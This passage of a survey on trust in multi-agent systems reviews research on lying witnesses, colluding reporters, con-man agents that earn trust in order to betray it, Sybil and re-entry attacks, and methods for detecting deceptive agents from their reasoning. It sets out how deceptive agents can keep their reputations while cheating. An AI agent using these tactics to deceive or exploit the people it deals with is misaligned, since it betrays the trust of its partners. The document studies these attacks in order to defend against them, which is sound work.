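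The result with only liars shows a limit of pulling opinions towards ignorance. TRAVOS discards the liars' opinions, but the listener could instead reverse them, as with the announcements of an agent that almost always lies. Reversing them would be risky if a liar noticed and began to tell the truth.

The filter had a small advantage when every witness was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past interactions with each. Teacy and colleagues thought this was because the errors averaged out to zero, so the group's estimate was roughly right and removing outliers helped. The majority can therefore be reliable even when no individual witness is accurate, as long as the errors are independent and not deliberate.

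In another experiment, the consumer now had some dealings of its own with providers, but only ten past interactions with each witness. When half the witnesses lied, adding their opinions temporarily made the consumer's estimates worse than using its own dealings alone. This effect disappeared with twenty interactions per witness.

TRAVOS divides the agent's ten interactions among five intervals, so if they are evenly spread, the agent has only two outcomes with which to judge each opinion. Suppose a liar reports 0.7 for providers whose true success rate is 0.3. There is a 51% chance that at least one of the two interactions succeeds, which raises the liar's *ρ* from its starting value of 0.20 to 0.25 or 0.30. If both fail, *ρ* falls to 0.06. An honest witness reporting 0.7 can end up with any of the same three values, so at this stage the agent can easily confuse the two.

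Like Yu and Singh's rule, TRAVOS also can't expose slander that scares the agent away from a provider.

### Paying for reports that match

Filters and accuracy records treat a witness's motives as fixed. In *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, Jurca and Faltings examined those motives and found that a selfish agent has little reason to be honest. Any report helps its competitors, and praising other agents lowers its standing relative to theirs, while slandering them raises it. They also thought Yu and Singh's model was unrealistic because it gave agents no incentive to report at all.

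Their scheme adds brokers, called R-agents, that buy and sell reports. Before dealing with a partner, an agent buys the partner's reputation from a broker. Afterwards it can sell the broker a report of 1 if the partner cooperated or 0 if it defected. The broker can't see what really happened, so it uses the next witness as a check:

- If the next report about the same partner is identical, the broker pays a fixed price.
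- If it differs, the broker pays nothing.

Brokers set the price of information so that they break even. A truthful agent should then at least recover what it spends, while a liar gradually runs out of money. In a second version in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, Jurca and Faltings used a separate currency for reports, which agents cannot exchange for their earnings in the game. An agent that runs out of this currency can no longer buy information.

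The scheme relies on agents tending to repeat their moves. If a partner cooperates with probability *p* in every game, it makes the same move twice in a row with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 0.5. For *p* = 0.9 this probability is 0.82, so if the next witness is honest, a witness that always tells the truth earns the price 82% of the time, and one that always reports the opposite earns it 18% of the time. For *p* = 0.5 the two strategies earn the same.

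Jurca and Faltings concluded that truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by lying as long as all the others tell the truth. Their argument for this assumes that witnesses do not collude and know nothing about how the partner behaves. For the longer run, when witnesses do know something, they gave stricter conditions:

- After the partner cooperates, the chance that it cooperates next time must be above 0.5.
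- After the partner defects, the chance that it defects next time must also be above 0.5.

Jurca and Faltings also proved that no payment based on later reports can guarantee honesty if a partner's moves don't depend on its earlier ones and the witness knows how often the partner cooperates. In that case, the witness learns nothing new about the reports to come from what it has just seen. They called this result striking because many reputation systems, including the models of Schillo's group and of Yu and Singh, assume that partners behave this way.

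### When the truth pays less

The condition on defection is hard to meet when a witness knows that its partner usually cooperates, and the scheme itself supplies that knowledge. Suppose a witness buys a partner's reputation, learns that it cooperated in 9 games out of 10, and then sees it defect. If the witness treats the games as independent and starts from a flat distribution, it now has Beta(10, 3). It gives the next report a probability of 10/13, or 0.77, of being "cooperated", so a false report of cooperation is more than three times as likely to earn the price as the truth. The broker therefore rewards witnesses for hiding the first signs that a trusted agent has started to cheat.

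Paying more for unexpected reports can solve this. In the example, a witness that has seen a defection expects the next report to be "defected" with probability 3/13, compared with 2/13 if it has seen cooperation. Suppose the broker pays a basic price for matching reports of cooperation and four times as much for matching reports of defection. After a defection, a witness earns an average of 12/13 of the basic price by telling the truth and 10/13 by lying. After cooperation, it earns 11/13 by telling the truth and 8/13 by lying. Any ratio between about 3.3 and 5.5 would work here, but the range depends on what witnesses believe about the partner.

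Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already proposed payments that adapt to such beliefs. They used scoring rules, which reward a forecast by how well it matches the outcome. Jurca and Faltings objected that a broker must know accurately how agents behave before setting these payments, which is unrealistic in a new or changing market. They accepted the stricter conditions on behaviour to get a rule that brokers could use from the start.

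Later work relied more on how an experience changes a witness's beliefs. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* gives the example of a client that has trouble with a web service and then thinks it more likely that others will too. A broker can exploit even a small shift in belief if it sets the payments correctly. In another paper, Jurca and Faltings used linear optimisation to look for the cheapest payments that outweigh the cost of reporting and the potential gain from lying.

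Truthful reporting may also not be the only equilibrium. If every witness reports "cooperated" regardless of what it saw, all the reports match and the brokers pay every time. No single witness can gain by switching to the truth, and all of them earn more than they would if they all reported honestly. Witnesses can reach this state without conspiring if each one notices that positive reports usually get paid.

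### What the payment experiments found

*Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management* describes a simulation of 10,000 trading agents and ten brokers. When 1% of the agents lied, truthful agents ended up wealthier than liars. The second paper describes a harder test, in which 5,000 agents each played about 1,000 prisoner's dilemma games. 10% of the agents always lied, and another 10% lied half the time. Both groups lost all their reputation money, and the constant liars lost it sooner. In the same environment, using the reputation service eliminated about 40% of the games in which somebody defected.

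Jurca and Faltings chose agent behaviour that satisfies their conditions. In the second simulation, an agent cooperated with probability 0.88 after cooperating and defected with probability 0.60 after defecting, so agents cooperate in about 77% of games overall. If all other witnesses are honest, a truthful witness is paid for about 82% of its reports, while one that always reports "cooperated" without looking is paid for 77%. The experiment did not include a witness that always reports cooperation. Such a witness would have been harder to bankrupt than the liars they tested, and it would have hidden every defection.

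Neither paper measures the error in agents' reputations in a way that allows direct comparison with TRAVOS. The experiments show that certain liars lose money, which supports the claim about incentives, but they don't show how quickly a buyer could recognise a cheat.

### When most witnesses lie

In *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013) note that some trust models make the simplifying assumption that most witnesses are reliable. (The first author is Han Yu, not the Bin Yu who worked with Singh.) The assumption may seem safe for a whole society but still fail for a particular enquiry. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a provider that no witness has dealt with. Honest witnesses have nothing to report, so the only agents that offer an opinion are those with a reason to lie.

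Jurca and Faltings worked out what liars do to a reputation when brokers simply average all reports. If a share *L* of witnesses lie, the reputation of an agent that cooperates with probability *p* settles at

(1 − *L*) × *p* + *L* × average false report

False reports average 1 − *p* when witnesses reverse the truth, 0 when they always report a defection, and 0.5 when they answer at random. The table gives the resulting reputations of a good agent (*p* = 0.9) and a bad one (*p* = 0.2), in that order.

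| Share of liars | Liars reverse the truth | Liars always report defection | Liars answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 and 0.35 | 0.68 and 0.15 | 0.80 and 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.70 and 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.30 and 0.65 | 0.23 and 0.05 | 0.60 and 0.43 |

When half of the witnesses reverse their reports, reputation becomes useless, and when more than half do, the bad agent looks better than the good one. Witnesses who slander everyone never change the order of the agents' reputations. An agent that only wants the best available partner can therefore still find it, but one that requires a reputation above 0.5 will refuse to deal with anybody once half of the witnesses slander. Witnesses who answer at random do the least damage.

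Payments don't remove this limit. Jurca and Faltings calculate that truthful reports earn more than false ones only while fewer than half of all reports are false. The limit applies to reports, not agents, so a society in which 80% of agents lie half the time is still within it, because only 40% of reports are false. Beyond the limit, the next report is more likely to be false than true, and the brokers end up paying for lies and bankrupting honest witnesses. Of the three methods, TRAVOS depends least on how many witnesses lie, because an agent can learn to ignore each liar individually. But the agent still needs some honest witnesses, or dealings of its own, to replace the opinions it ignores.

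### Colluding reporters

A group of agents far smaller than a majority can defeat the payment scheme by coordinating their reports. Jurca and Faltings acknowledged that two agents are enough, since one can repeatedly file false praise for the other. A third agent would make this profitable, because when two accomplices take turns praising the same agent, each report matches the next and the broker pays for both. The accomplices get back more than they spend because the price of information is set for witnesses whose reports sometimes fail to match.

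The second version of the scheme uses digital signatures to stop outsiders from tampering with a reputation. Before a game, each player signs two updated copies of its own record, one with an extra good report and one with an extra bad report, and its partner later files one of them. An agent therefore can't slander a player that has never agreed to a game with it. The rule also helps colluders, because they can sign whatever records they need for games that never took place.

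Jurca and Faltings (2004) instead compared the two partners' reports of the same transaction. This removes the need to guess how an agent will behave next time, and a disagreement shows that at least one report is wrong. However, the comparison doesn't detect false reports that both partners have agreed on.

Colluding witnesses can also mislead the beta filter by supplying most of a seller's ratings, which is easy when the seller is new. TRAVOS gives unfamiliar accomplices little weight, but their opinions still add up. At a starting accuracy of 0.20, a report of 9 successes in 10 counts as about 0.63 successes and 0.25 failures. A hundred new accounts filing that report would contribute 63 successes and 25 failures, producing a mean of 0.71.

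Jøsang and Ismail describe a case from eBay in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for US$135,805. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through. Two of the men had built up good ratings, partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. A perfect filter would have removed the ratings they gave each other but kept those from the honest sales, because they were true.

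## Agents that earn trust in order to betray it

The men who tried to sell the fake painting had earned some of their good ratings through honest sales. An agent can deliberately earn trust this way and then betray it for profit. If its victims forgive it quickly enough, it can do this repeatedly.

Salehi-Abari and White modelled the repeated version in 2009 and named it the con-man attack. Their con-man cooperates a fixed number of times, *θ*, then defects once and starts again. They had seen something similar on eBay, where a seller could ship 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and still have a rating above 90%. The con-man in the model deceives by cooperating until the victim expects it to continue, and it sends no false messages.

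In each simulation, a con-man dealt with one victim 400 times. The victim used one of three published trust models, and *θ* was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40. The victim copied the con-man's previous move in every round, regardless of how much it trusted the con-man. The experiments therefore show whether the con-man still looked trustworthy, but not how much it gained.

### Yu and Singh's rule of 2000

One of the three models came from Yu and Singh (2000), in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, which predates their use of belief functions. An agent gives each peer a trust value *T* between −1 and 1, starting at 0, and changes it after every dealing. If *T* is positive, the rule is

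after cooperation: *T* becomes *T* + *a* × (1 − *T*)

after defection: *T* becomes (*T* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*), as long as *T* is at least *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants between 0 and 1. If *T* is positive but smaller than *b*, the divisor after a defection is 1 − *T*, and trust drops below zero. Mirror-image formulas apply to negative trust.

Yu and Singh wanted reputations to be hard to build and easy to tear down, so they made *b* larger than *a*. They contrasted this with Marsh's model, in which an agent could cheat a sizeable fraction of the time while its reputation kept rising.

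Their own rule has much the same weakness, which is easiest to see from the gap between *T* and full trust, 1 − *T*. Each cooperation multiplies this gap by 1 − *a*, and each defection divides it by 1 − *b*. The number of cooperations that repair one defection is therefore

*n* = ln(1 − *b*) ÷ ln(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.3, *n* is 6.95, so seven cooperations are enough. A defection reduces a trust value of 0.80 to 0.71, and seven cooperations bring it back to 0.80. An agent that cheats every eighth time can therefore keep its standing indefinitely. The formula doesn't depend on the agent's current trust or on how many times it has cheated before. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White derive the same formula for defections that push trust below zero.

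Cooperating seven times per defection is enough to maintain high trust but not to build it. If a stranger follows this cycle from the start, its trust reaches 0.30 after seven cooperations and falls back almost to 0 when it defects. It needs 32 cooperations in a row to reach 0.8. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, therefore gave their con-man a more flexible plan. It cooperates until its trust reaches a chosen target, defects, and then cooperates just long enough to reach the target again.

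The 2009 simulations used a harsher penalty, with *b* = 0.5, which raises the number of cooperations needed to make up for a defection to 14. Con-men with *θ* of 20 or more still ended up trusted. The penalty also shrinks as trust grows. With *b* = 0.5, a defection cuts trust from 0.6 to 0.2, but from 0.99 only to 0.98. A con-man with *θ* = 20 has a trust value of about 0.98 just before its tenth defection, so that defection does little damage to its reputation.

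### Models that favour recent conduct

The other two models, Regret and FIRE, average past ratings and give recent ones more weight. In these experiments a cooperation counted as +1 and a defection as −1.

Regret weights each rating in proportion to its place in the sequence. The 100th rating counts a hundred times as much as the first, but the 400th counts only slightly more than the 390th. Over a long record, trust in a con-man therefore settles close to the plain average of the con-man's ratings, (*θ* − 1) ÷ (*θ* + 1).

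FIRE gives older ratings exponentially less weight, and in these tests a rating lost half its weight every five dealings. One defection after a long run of cooperation lowers trust from nearly 1 to 0.74. Every five cooperations then halve the remaining gap, so trust returns to about 0.98 after 20. Discounting old ratings this quickly makes it easier to detect an agent that starts defecting permanently, but it also helps an agent that cheats only occasionally to regain trust.

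| Cooperations per defection (*θ*) | Yu and Singh | Regret, settled trust | FIRE, lowest trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not trusted | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | Not trusted | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20 | Trusted | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 30 | Trusted | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 40 | Trusted | 0.95 | 0.74 |

In the 2010 paper, Salehi-Abari and White added models based on the beta distribution, without a forgetting factor. A con-man that wants a trust value of 0.9 from such a model must cooperate nine times for each defection. It needs the same nine cooperations to reach an honesty ratio of 0.9 if it announces cooperation every time. They rated the beta models and Regret as the most vulnerable, because the con-man can plan its cycle knowing only the trust value it wants. Against FIRE or Yu and Singh's rule, it has to know the victim's settings to find the shortest cycle that works. This gives the victim limited protection,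 since a con-man that doesn't know the settings can cooperate for longer than it probably needs to.

The harm to the victim depends on the stakes of each game. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a victim that always cooperates with a partner that defects every eighth game averages 2.6 points a game, far more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. If all games matter equally, a high trust value for this partner is reasonable. Salehi-Abari and White describe a con-man that does serious harm by saving its defections for the largest deals, but their simulations counted every defection as equally bad.

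### Making each betrayal cost more

Salehi-Abari and White explain their remedy with two bakers who buy flour from a miller called Bob. Carol orders 50 kg a day, doubles the order after ten good deliveries, and goes back to 50 kg when Bob sends poor flour. Bob can repeat this trick for as long as he likes. Alice starts the same way, but after the first bad delivery she orders only 40 kg and requires twice as many good deliveries before she doubles the order. She cuts her starting order again each time he cheats, and after five cycles she cancels the contract.

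To make an agent behave like Alice, they kept Yu and Singh's rule but let its two constants change. After each defection,

*a* becomes *a* × (1 − *b*)

*b* becomes *b* + *g* × (1 − *b*)

where *g* is between 0 and 1. Trust then grows more slowly and falls further the next time. In 2009, *g* was about 0.37 times the size of the trust value, so a betrayal by a highly trusted agent had a larger effect. The 2010 simulations fixed it at 0.1. The table applies that version to an agent that starts with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.3.

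| Defection | *a* afterwards | *b* afterwards | Cooperations needed to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.035 | 0.37 | 13 |
| 2nd | 0.022 | 0.43 | 26 |
| 3rd | 0.013 | 0.49 | 54 |
| 4th | 0.006 | 0.54 | 122 |
| 5th | 0.003 | 0.59 | 302 |

Under the original rule, an agent would always need seven cooperations to regain the trust it lost by defecting. Under the new rule, the number keeps rising, and Salehi-Abari and White proved that no con-man who repeats a fixed cycle of cooperation and defection can therefore exploit it forever.

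The 2009 version is more forgiving in that each cooperation restores a share of what *a* has lost, equal to 1 − *b*. But *b* never decreases. In the simulations, the victim ended up with little trust in all five con-men, although it took longer to recognise those that cheated less often. Against the con-man with *θ* = 20, *a* finished at 0.00005 and *b* at 0.999. Other starting values for the two constants led to almost the same result.

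Salehi-Abari and White did not test an honest agent that makes mistakes, but their results imply that it would also lose trust. A seller whose carrier loses every twenty-first parcel would end up with the same low trust as the con-man with *θ* = 20, and trust would still end up low if 40 of every 41 orders arrived. Real accidents are less regular, but they also keep raising *b*, so a reliable seller with thousands of orders can eventually look less trustworthy than a newcomer that has cheated once.

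An agent can still regain trust in principle, but slowly. With the final constants from the *θ* = 20 experiment, an agent whose trust was 0 would need about 165 faultless dealings to reach 0.5, compared with 14 for a newcomer. One lost parcel would then drop its trust to −0.998. A designer could help honest sellers by letting *b* fall after a long period of good conduct, but a patient con-man could behave well for just as long.

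The remedy also doesn't prevent a first betrayal. Salehi-Abari and White say they aim only to stop a con-man from repeating the trick, not to identify it before it cheats. Since each victim keeps its own constants, a con-man in a market of thousands could cheat every buyer once and never face the harsher rule. To prevent this, buyers would have to warn each other, and some may not notice that anything is wrong.

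### Agents that trust everybody

Salehi-Abari and White studied such agents in a 2009 paper for the AAMAS *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies*. A naive agent cooperates with every partner, accepts every request for a connection and never ends one. It gives the highest rating to any agent it is asked about. The paper's example is an eBay buyer who receives unsatisfactory goods, rates the seller highly anyway and keeps buying. In Demolombe's terms, a naive agent is sincere, since it believes its own bad advice, but not credible.

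In the simulations, 200 agents played repeated prisoner's dilemma games with their neighbours. About a third were malicious and always defected. Trust-aware agents used Yu and Singh's rule to update their trust in each neighbour, and dropped any whose conduct made it untrustworthy. When there were no naive agents, the trust-aware agents had completely isolated the malicious ones by step 400.

Replacing 11% of the population with naive agents prevented this separation. Trust-aware agents stayed connected to the naive agents, which had always cooperated with them, and the naive agents stayed connected to the malicious ones. The trust-aware agents lost almost nothing directly and still averaged about 3 points a game, but the malicious agents could keep exploiting the naive ones.

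In further runs, naive agents replaced more and more of the trust-aware ones. Malicious agents earned more each time and overtook the trust-aware agents when 44% of the population was naive. A rough calculation gives the same turning point. If malicious agents play only against naive agents, for 5 points, and against one another, for 1, they average more than 3 points once over half of their games are against naive agents. With 34 malicious agents in every hundred, 33 naive ones are just too few and 44 are enough. Beyond that point, a selfish agent would do better to cheat than to cooperate with careful partners.

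Direct dealings cannot reveal a naive agent, since it never defects. The paper therefore adds a second trust value for each neighbour, based on its quality as a witness. An agent picks a peer it knows to be untrustworthy and asks all its neighbours about it. Malicious agents, which report the opposite of the truth, and naive agents both praise the peer. The asker lowers its trust in them as witnesses and eventually drops them. With this test, the trust-aware agents separated themselves from both groups.

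The simulation makes the test somewhat easier than it should be because, after each answer, the witness's program sends the asker a signal showing whether the answer matched the witness's private opinion, which a real liar would not do. But an asker with its own experience of the peer could judge the answer without the signal.

The solution penalizes naive agents, even though they have cheated nobody. Once careful agents cut them off, they are left with only other naive agents and the malicious ones as partners. This protects the careful agents but doesn't stop the exploitation. Warning the naive agents might help more, if they could act on the warning.

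### Returning under a new name

Every rule so far attaches a record to a name. If agents can take a new name at will, one with a bad record can return as a stranger. Nojoumian (2017) lists this as the re-entry attack in *Rational Trust Modeling*. No change to the update rule can prevent it, because a returning cheat and an honest newcomer have the same empty record and must receive the same trust value. In *DART*, a framework for testing trust models, Salehi-Abari and White treat authentication as a separate component and argue that researchers should analyse attacks on it separately.

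Agents can also limit any punishment by rejoining under a new name. Under Yu and Singh's rule, strangers start at 0, so an agent whose trust has fallen to −0.6 can return to 0 at once by rejoining, and harsher penalties give it more reason to do so.

Under the version of the con-man remedy in the table, a con-man who wants a trust value of at least 0.8 before each defection needs 32 cooperations to build up a new name. That is fewer than the 54 needed to repair a third defection. The con-man therefore needs the fewest cooperations if it uses each name for two defections and then drops it, which takes 32 + 13 = 45 cooperations, or 22.5 per defection. The remedy still about triples the original seven cooperations per defection, but the number can no longer rise without limit.

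### Running many names at once

An attacker can also run several identities at once, which Nojoumian lists as the Sybil attack. If fifty accounts each cheat once, the cheating looks like fifty separate lapses, so a rule that punishes repetition never applies. A buyer that abandons one account may choose another from the same owner. The accounts can also supply the false ratings and staged deals that mislead filters on testimony.

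Buyers who ignored all reports from others would avoid false ratings, but a seller could still cheat many of them once each. Pooling their reports would expose a seller who did this from a single account, but neither approach links two accounts to the same owner.

### What the defences cost newcomers

The simplest defence is to give strangers little trust. If a community using Yu and Singh's rule with *a* = 0.05 starts newcomers at −0.5 instead of 0, a newcomer must cooperate 14 times to reach 0. An honest agent does this only once, but a cheat must repeat it every time it changes its name.

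A newcomer can earn trust only if other agents will deal with it. Yu and Singh's agents defect against any peer whose trust is at or below a lower threshold. If newcomers start below that threshold, every agent defects against them, and they may have little reason to cooperate. This hurts honest agents without contacts, while an attacker with many accounts can arrange deals among those accounts.

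An entry fee doesn't depend on finding a willing partner. If a new name costs 50 dollars, a seller gains nothing by keeping a payment of 30 dollars and starting again, though it still gains by keeping 1,000. The fee also makes multiple identities expensive, since a hundred accounts cost 5,000 dollars. But small traders pay more per order. An honest seller with 500 orders pays 10 cents an order, while one with five pays 10 dollars. A refundable deposit would be fairer to sellers that stay honest, but they need the money in advance, and somebody has to decide when a seller has forfeited it.

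Nojoumian proposes counting a seller's time in the market when calculating trust. In his example, two sellers can each offer a sound item for 3 dollars or a faulty one for 2, and buyers who can't tell the difference choose the cheaper one. If both sell sound items, each expects 1.50 dollars per buyer. If only one switches to faulty items, that seller earns 2 dollars, and if both switch, each expects 1, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Under his proposal, an older seller gains more trust than a newer one for the same good conduct, so a seller who abandons an old name gives up future customers.

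Nojoumian's proposal also makes an older seller lose less trust when it cheats. This protects established honest sellers from an occasional accident, but it protects established con-men too. Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage even if their service is better. Nojoumian also requires a reasonable number of transactions, so that accounts do not become trusted just by waiting. An attacker could still meet that requirement with staged deals.

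Checking the identity of every owner would address both evasions more directly. The check has to cover owners, not just agents, because one company can run a thousand programs. But identity checks take away honest users' privacy and exclude those who can't produce the required documents. They also require an authority to issue or verify identities, the kind of central institution Schillo's group had hoped an agent society could do without.

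## Detecting deception from messages and reasoning

An agent with a trust model learns about deceit from deals that have already gone wrong, and a deceiver can escape its record by changing its name. Some researchers therefore looked for signs of deceit in what an agent says, which might expose even a first lie. Johnson and Santos (2004), in *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I*, noted that most work on deception among agents relied on a history of interaction, and proposed using the correlations between agents' opinions instead. If an agent that usually agrees with certain others suddenly disagrees with them, an observer has reason to suspect it, even if nobody has ever caught it cheating.

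They studied advice rather than trade. Programs that support diagnosis or other decisions often combine knowledge from several experts. Most designers had applied the benevolence assumption to these experts too, assuming that they all act in good faith.

### Wording and reasoning

Li and Santos (2011), in *Deception detection in human reasoning*, put people's average success at spotting lies at around chance and thought training unlikely to help. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that people overlook, such as changes in breathing rate or, in written text, the length of sentences. Merritts, in *Online Deception Detection Using BDI Agents*, used software agents that work with little human help to search for deception.

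Detecting deception from verbal cues requires free text, which people and agents built on language models produce. Most of the agents described so far exchange only numbers or fixed phrases, and a rating of 0.1 looks the same whether or not it is honest.

Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, also objected that speakers can easily control their wording and that the question partly determines it. An answer to "Did you go to class today?" begins with "Yes, I" or "No, I" whether or not it is true. They looked instead at which claims a speaker makes and how these fit together. *Thayer researchers develop method of detecting lies* (The Dartmouth, 2019) gives their example of somebody who claims to have walked the dog. The claim implies that the weather was tolerable, so it is doubtful if there was a tornado outside.

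In Li and Santos's account, a truthful speaker reasons from evidence to a conclusion, while a deceiver starts with the conclusion and picks claims that support it, including some it doesn't believe. Those claims should differ from what the deceiver would normally say, so an observer who can predict its normal opinions can compare the claims with them.

### Predicting an agent's opinion

Santos and Johnson (2004), in *Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems*, took the prediction step from collaborative filtering, the technique that websites use to guess how a customer will rate a film from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. Li and Santos used the version from GroupLens, a 1994 system for recommending internet news articles. Its standard formula is

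expected opinion = agent's average + sum of [*r* × (neighbour's opinion − neighbour's average)] ÷ sum of |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the agent's past opinions and a neighbour's. It runs from −1, if one always goes up when the other goes down, to +1, if they always move together.

Suppose a buyer asks four advisers how likely a supplier is to deliver on time, and wants to check adviser D, whose past opinions average 0.60. The other three answer as follows (the figures are illustrative).

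| Adviser | Correlation with D | Average past opinion | Opinion now | Correlation × change from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.27 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.06 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.43, and the absolute values of the correlations add up to 2.0. D's expected opinion is therefore 0.60 + 0.43 ÷ 2.0, or 0.815. C's low opinion raises this value because C and D usually disagree.

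The buyer then compares the gap with the formula's usual error. If the errors in past predictions of D's opinions averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and D now answers 0.40, the gap is just over four standard deviations. With a threshold of three, the buyer treats D as a suspect.

The beta reputation system's filter for false ratings compares every rater with the same group average. Here each agent has its own expected opinion, so pessimism from a habitually pessimistic agent is not suspicious, and an agent that regularly contradicts a neighbour can even help predict that neighbour's view.

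*On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems* (Santos and Li, 2010) used such correlations to predict agents' reasoning. Santos and Li's experiments supported the method and examined how various factors changed the detection rate. They also ran preliminary tests with more than one deceiver and with honest errors as well as lies. In 2012, Li and Santos used the same check for inconsistency in a more detailed study of one deceiver.

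### A simulated false accusation

Li and Santos needed a case where they knew both the truth and the deceiver's reasoning. They chose a fictional rape trial from a Hong Kong television drama, in which the plaintiff's accusation is false. She says the man came to her party uninvited, drugged her and raped her. In fact he was a fan she had invited, and she had taken the drugs herself.

Li and Santos represented her beliefs as a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is a claim and the links show how probable one claim is given others. For example, if the man knows her address, he drives her home with probability 0.9. The network had 16 claims, and the evidence in the case had settled four of them. To produce her false story, they added the rape to the network as if it were a known fact and worked out what else would then be likely. This story matched her claims in the drama on 13 of the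 16 points.

Calculating each claim's probability separately can lead to contradictory conclusions. If exactly one of ten people will win a lottery, each with a probability of 0.1, an agent that judged them one at a time would conclude that nobody wins. Li and Santos therefore first found the most probable complete set of answers. They then calculated the probability of each claim given that set's answers for all the other claims. Finally, they converted each probability into "true", "false" or "unknown", with 0.66 as the threshold for believing a claim.

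The plaintiff's neighbours were 29 truthful agents. Nineteen had slightly altered copies of her network, and ten had altered copies of a network for a genuine victim. Every agent answered truthfully 100 times with different evidence. The formula's correlations and usual error came from these answers.

The plaintiff changed nine claims between her honest story and her false one. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the check flagged eight of them. It missed her claim about where the drugs came from, which was 2.93 standard deviations from her expected answer. Apart from claims fixed by the evidence, she left three unchanged, and all three were within 0.5 standard deviations of her expected answers. Any threshold between 0.5 and 2.9 would therefore have separated the nine changed claims from these three.

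This is a good result, but it comes from one story by one deceiver, under favourable conditions. Nearly two thirds of the other agents were near-copies of her, which probably made her honest opinions easier to predict than if the others had been less like her.

Li and Santos also do not report how often the check would flag an honest story. If prediction errors followed a normal curve, an honest answer's error would be more than three standard deviations from the mean about 0.27% of the time. An honest story with 12 independent answers would contain at least one such error about 3% of the time. If one story in a hundred were a lie and the check caught every lie, about a quarter of the flagged stories would be lies. Requiring several flagged claims would remove most of these false alarms, and the plaintiff had eight flagged claims. But this requirement would not help with honest agents that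 change several opinions at once.

### Separating lies from mistakes

Li and Santos first compared a speaker's opinions with those expected of that speaker, and called a departure inconsistency. Because an unexpected claim may be a mistake rather than a lie, they also compared the speaker with honest agents that reached the same conclusion, and called a departure from those agents untruthfulness. The table gives both departures, in standard deviations, for five of the plaintiff's claims.

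| Subject of the claim | What she believed | What she claimed | Inconsistency | Untruthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she was nice to the man | Yes | No | 3.31 | 0.28 |
| Whether she cried for help | No | Yes | 3.37 | 0.41 |
| Where the drugs came from | Herself | The man | 2.93 | 0 |
| Whether he was new to the party club | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1.59 |
| Whether he refused to pay | Yes | Yes | 0.48 | 1.44 |

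The plaintiff's lies were more convincing than some of the claims she left unchanged. She described the man as new to the club and did not adjust this detail to fit her story. A genuine victim in the simulation would not have described him that way, because he would have had to be a regular to obtain drugs there.

Li and Santos expected three patterns in a lie that random errors would not produce:

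- Changes spread from the conclusion to the claims most closely connected with it, and leave distant details as they were.
- The claims a deceiver changes most are convincing, while the unconvincing ones are mostly details it neglected. Inconsistency and untruthfulness should therefore have a negative correlation.
- The changed claims serve the conclusion. An observer who knows the speaker's past reasoning should be able to predict them from the conclusion and the evidence.

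The plaintiff's story had all three patterns. The correlation between inconsistency and untruthfulness was −0.52, whereas in stories with random errors it ranged from 0.31 to 0.98. For the third pattern, Li and Santos could predict six of the seven changed claims in her story. They could predict none of the three in a sample story with random errors, and the rate was also zero in most of their other samples.

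However, the negative correlation depends on just the last two rows of the table, the details that the plaintiff neglected. Recalculating from the published figures without those two claims gives a correlation of about +0.35, which is within the range for random errors. A slightly more careful liar might therefore have passed this test.

Random errors are also an easy comparison, because honest mistakes are often not random. Suppose someone falsely tells adviser D that the supplier's factory has burned down. D will honestly lower its estimates of the supplier's stock and ability to take new orders, and will predict later deliveries. These errors spread from one false belief to the claims connected with it, and they support the conclusion that the supplier will fail. D's mistakes would therefore show the first and third patterns even though D has not lied. Li and Santos did not test errors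 of this kind.

### The honest dissenter

A dissenting expert can look even more like a liar. Suppose the factory really has flooded and D is the only adviser that knows. D honestly puts the chance of delivery at 0.10, while the formula predicts 0.815. The gap is about seven standard deviations, much larger than the gap for the earlier answer of 0.40. If the buyer discards D's opinion as suspicious, it loses its only useful warning.

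The method handles habitual dissent better than new dissent. If D has always taken a more negative view of suppliers than the others, the formula accounts for this through D's average. The method has difficulty when an expert departs from its own record because it has learned something.

Li and Santos considered two kinds of honest but unusual speaker. A person who changes their opinion contradicts their earlier views but argues like other honest people who hold the new opinion. An innovator argues unlike other people but consistently with their earlier views. A deceiver should therefore stand out by being both inconsistent and untruthful.

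But the plaintiff does not clearly meet both conditions. None of her claims was more than 1.59 standard deviations from those of the honest agents that agreed with her. At the threshold of three standard deviations that exposed her inconsistencies, she would be mistaken for someone who had changed her mind. Li and Santos say the gaps were small because they had designed her beliefs to resemble the genuine victim's. A lower threshold would catch the details she neglected but also flag more honest people with unusual stories.

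The simulation has a more basic problem. The plaintiff's network produces the false story when it treats the accusation as fact. Someone with the same network who sincerely believed the accusation would make the same calculation and tell the same story, so no test of the story alone could distinguish a liar from a sincere believer. Li and Santos accept that reasoning from a pretended belief can be identical to reasoning from a real one. They expect the stories to differ in practice because liars and truthful people start with different beliefs, but those beliefs need not differ when both have seen the same evidence.

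A dissenter differs from a liar in what it intends and in believing what it tells its listener. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore defines deception by an agent's beliefs and intentions, using a mathematical model of how agents' decisions affect one another.

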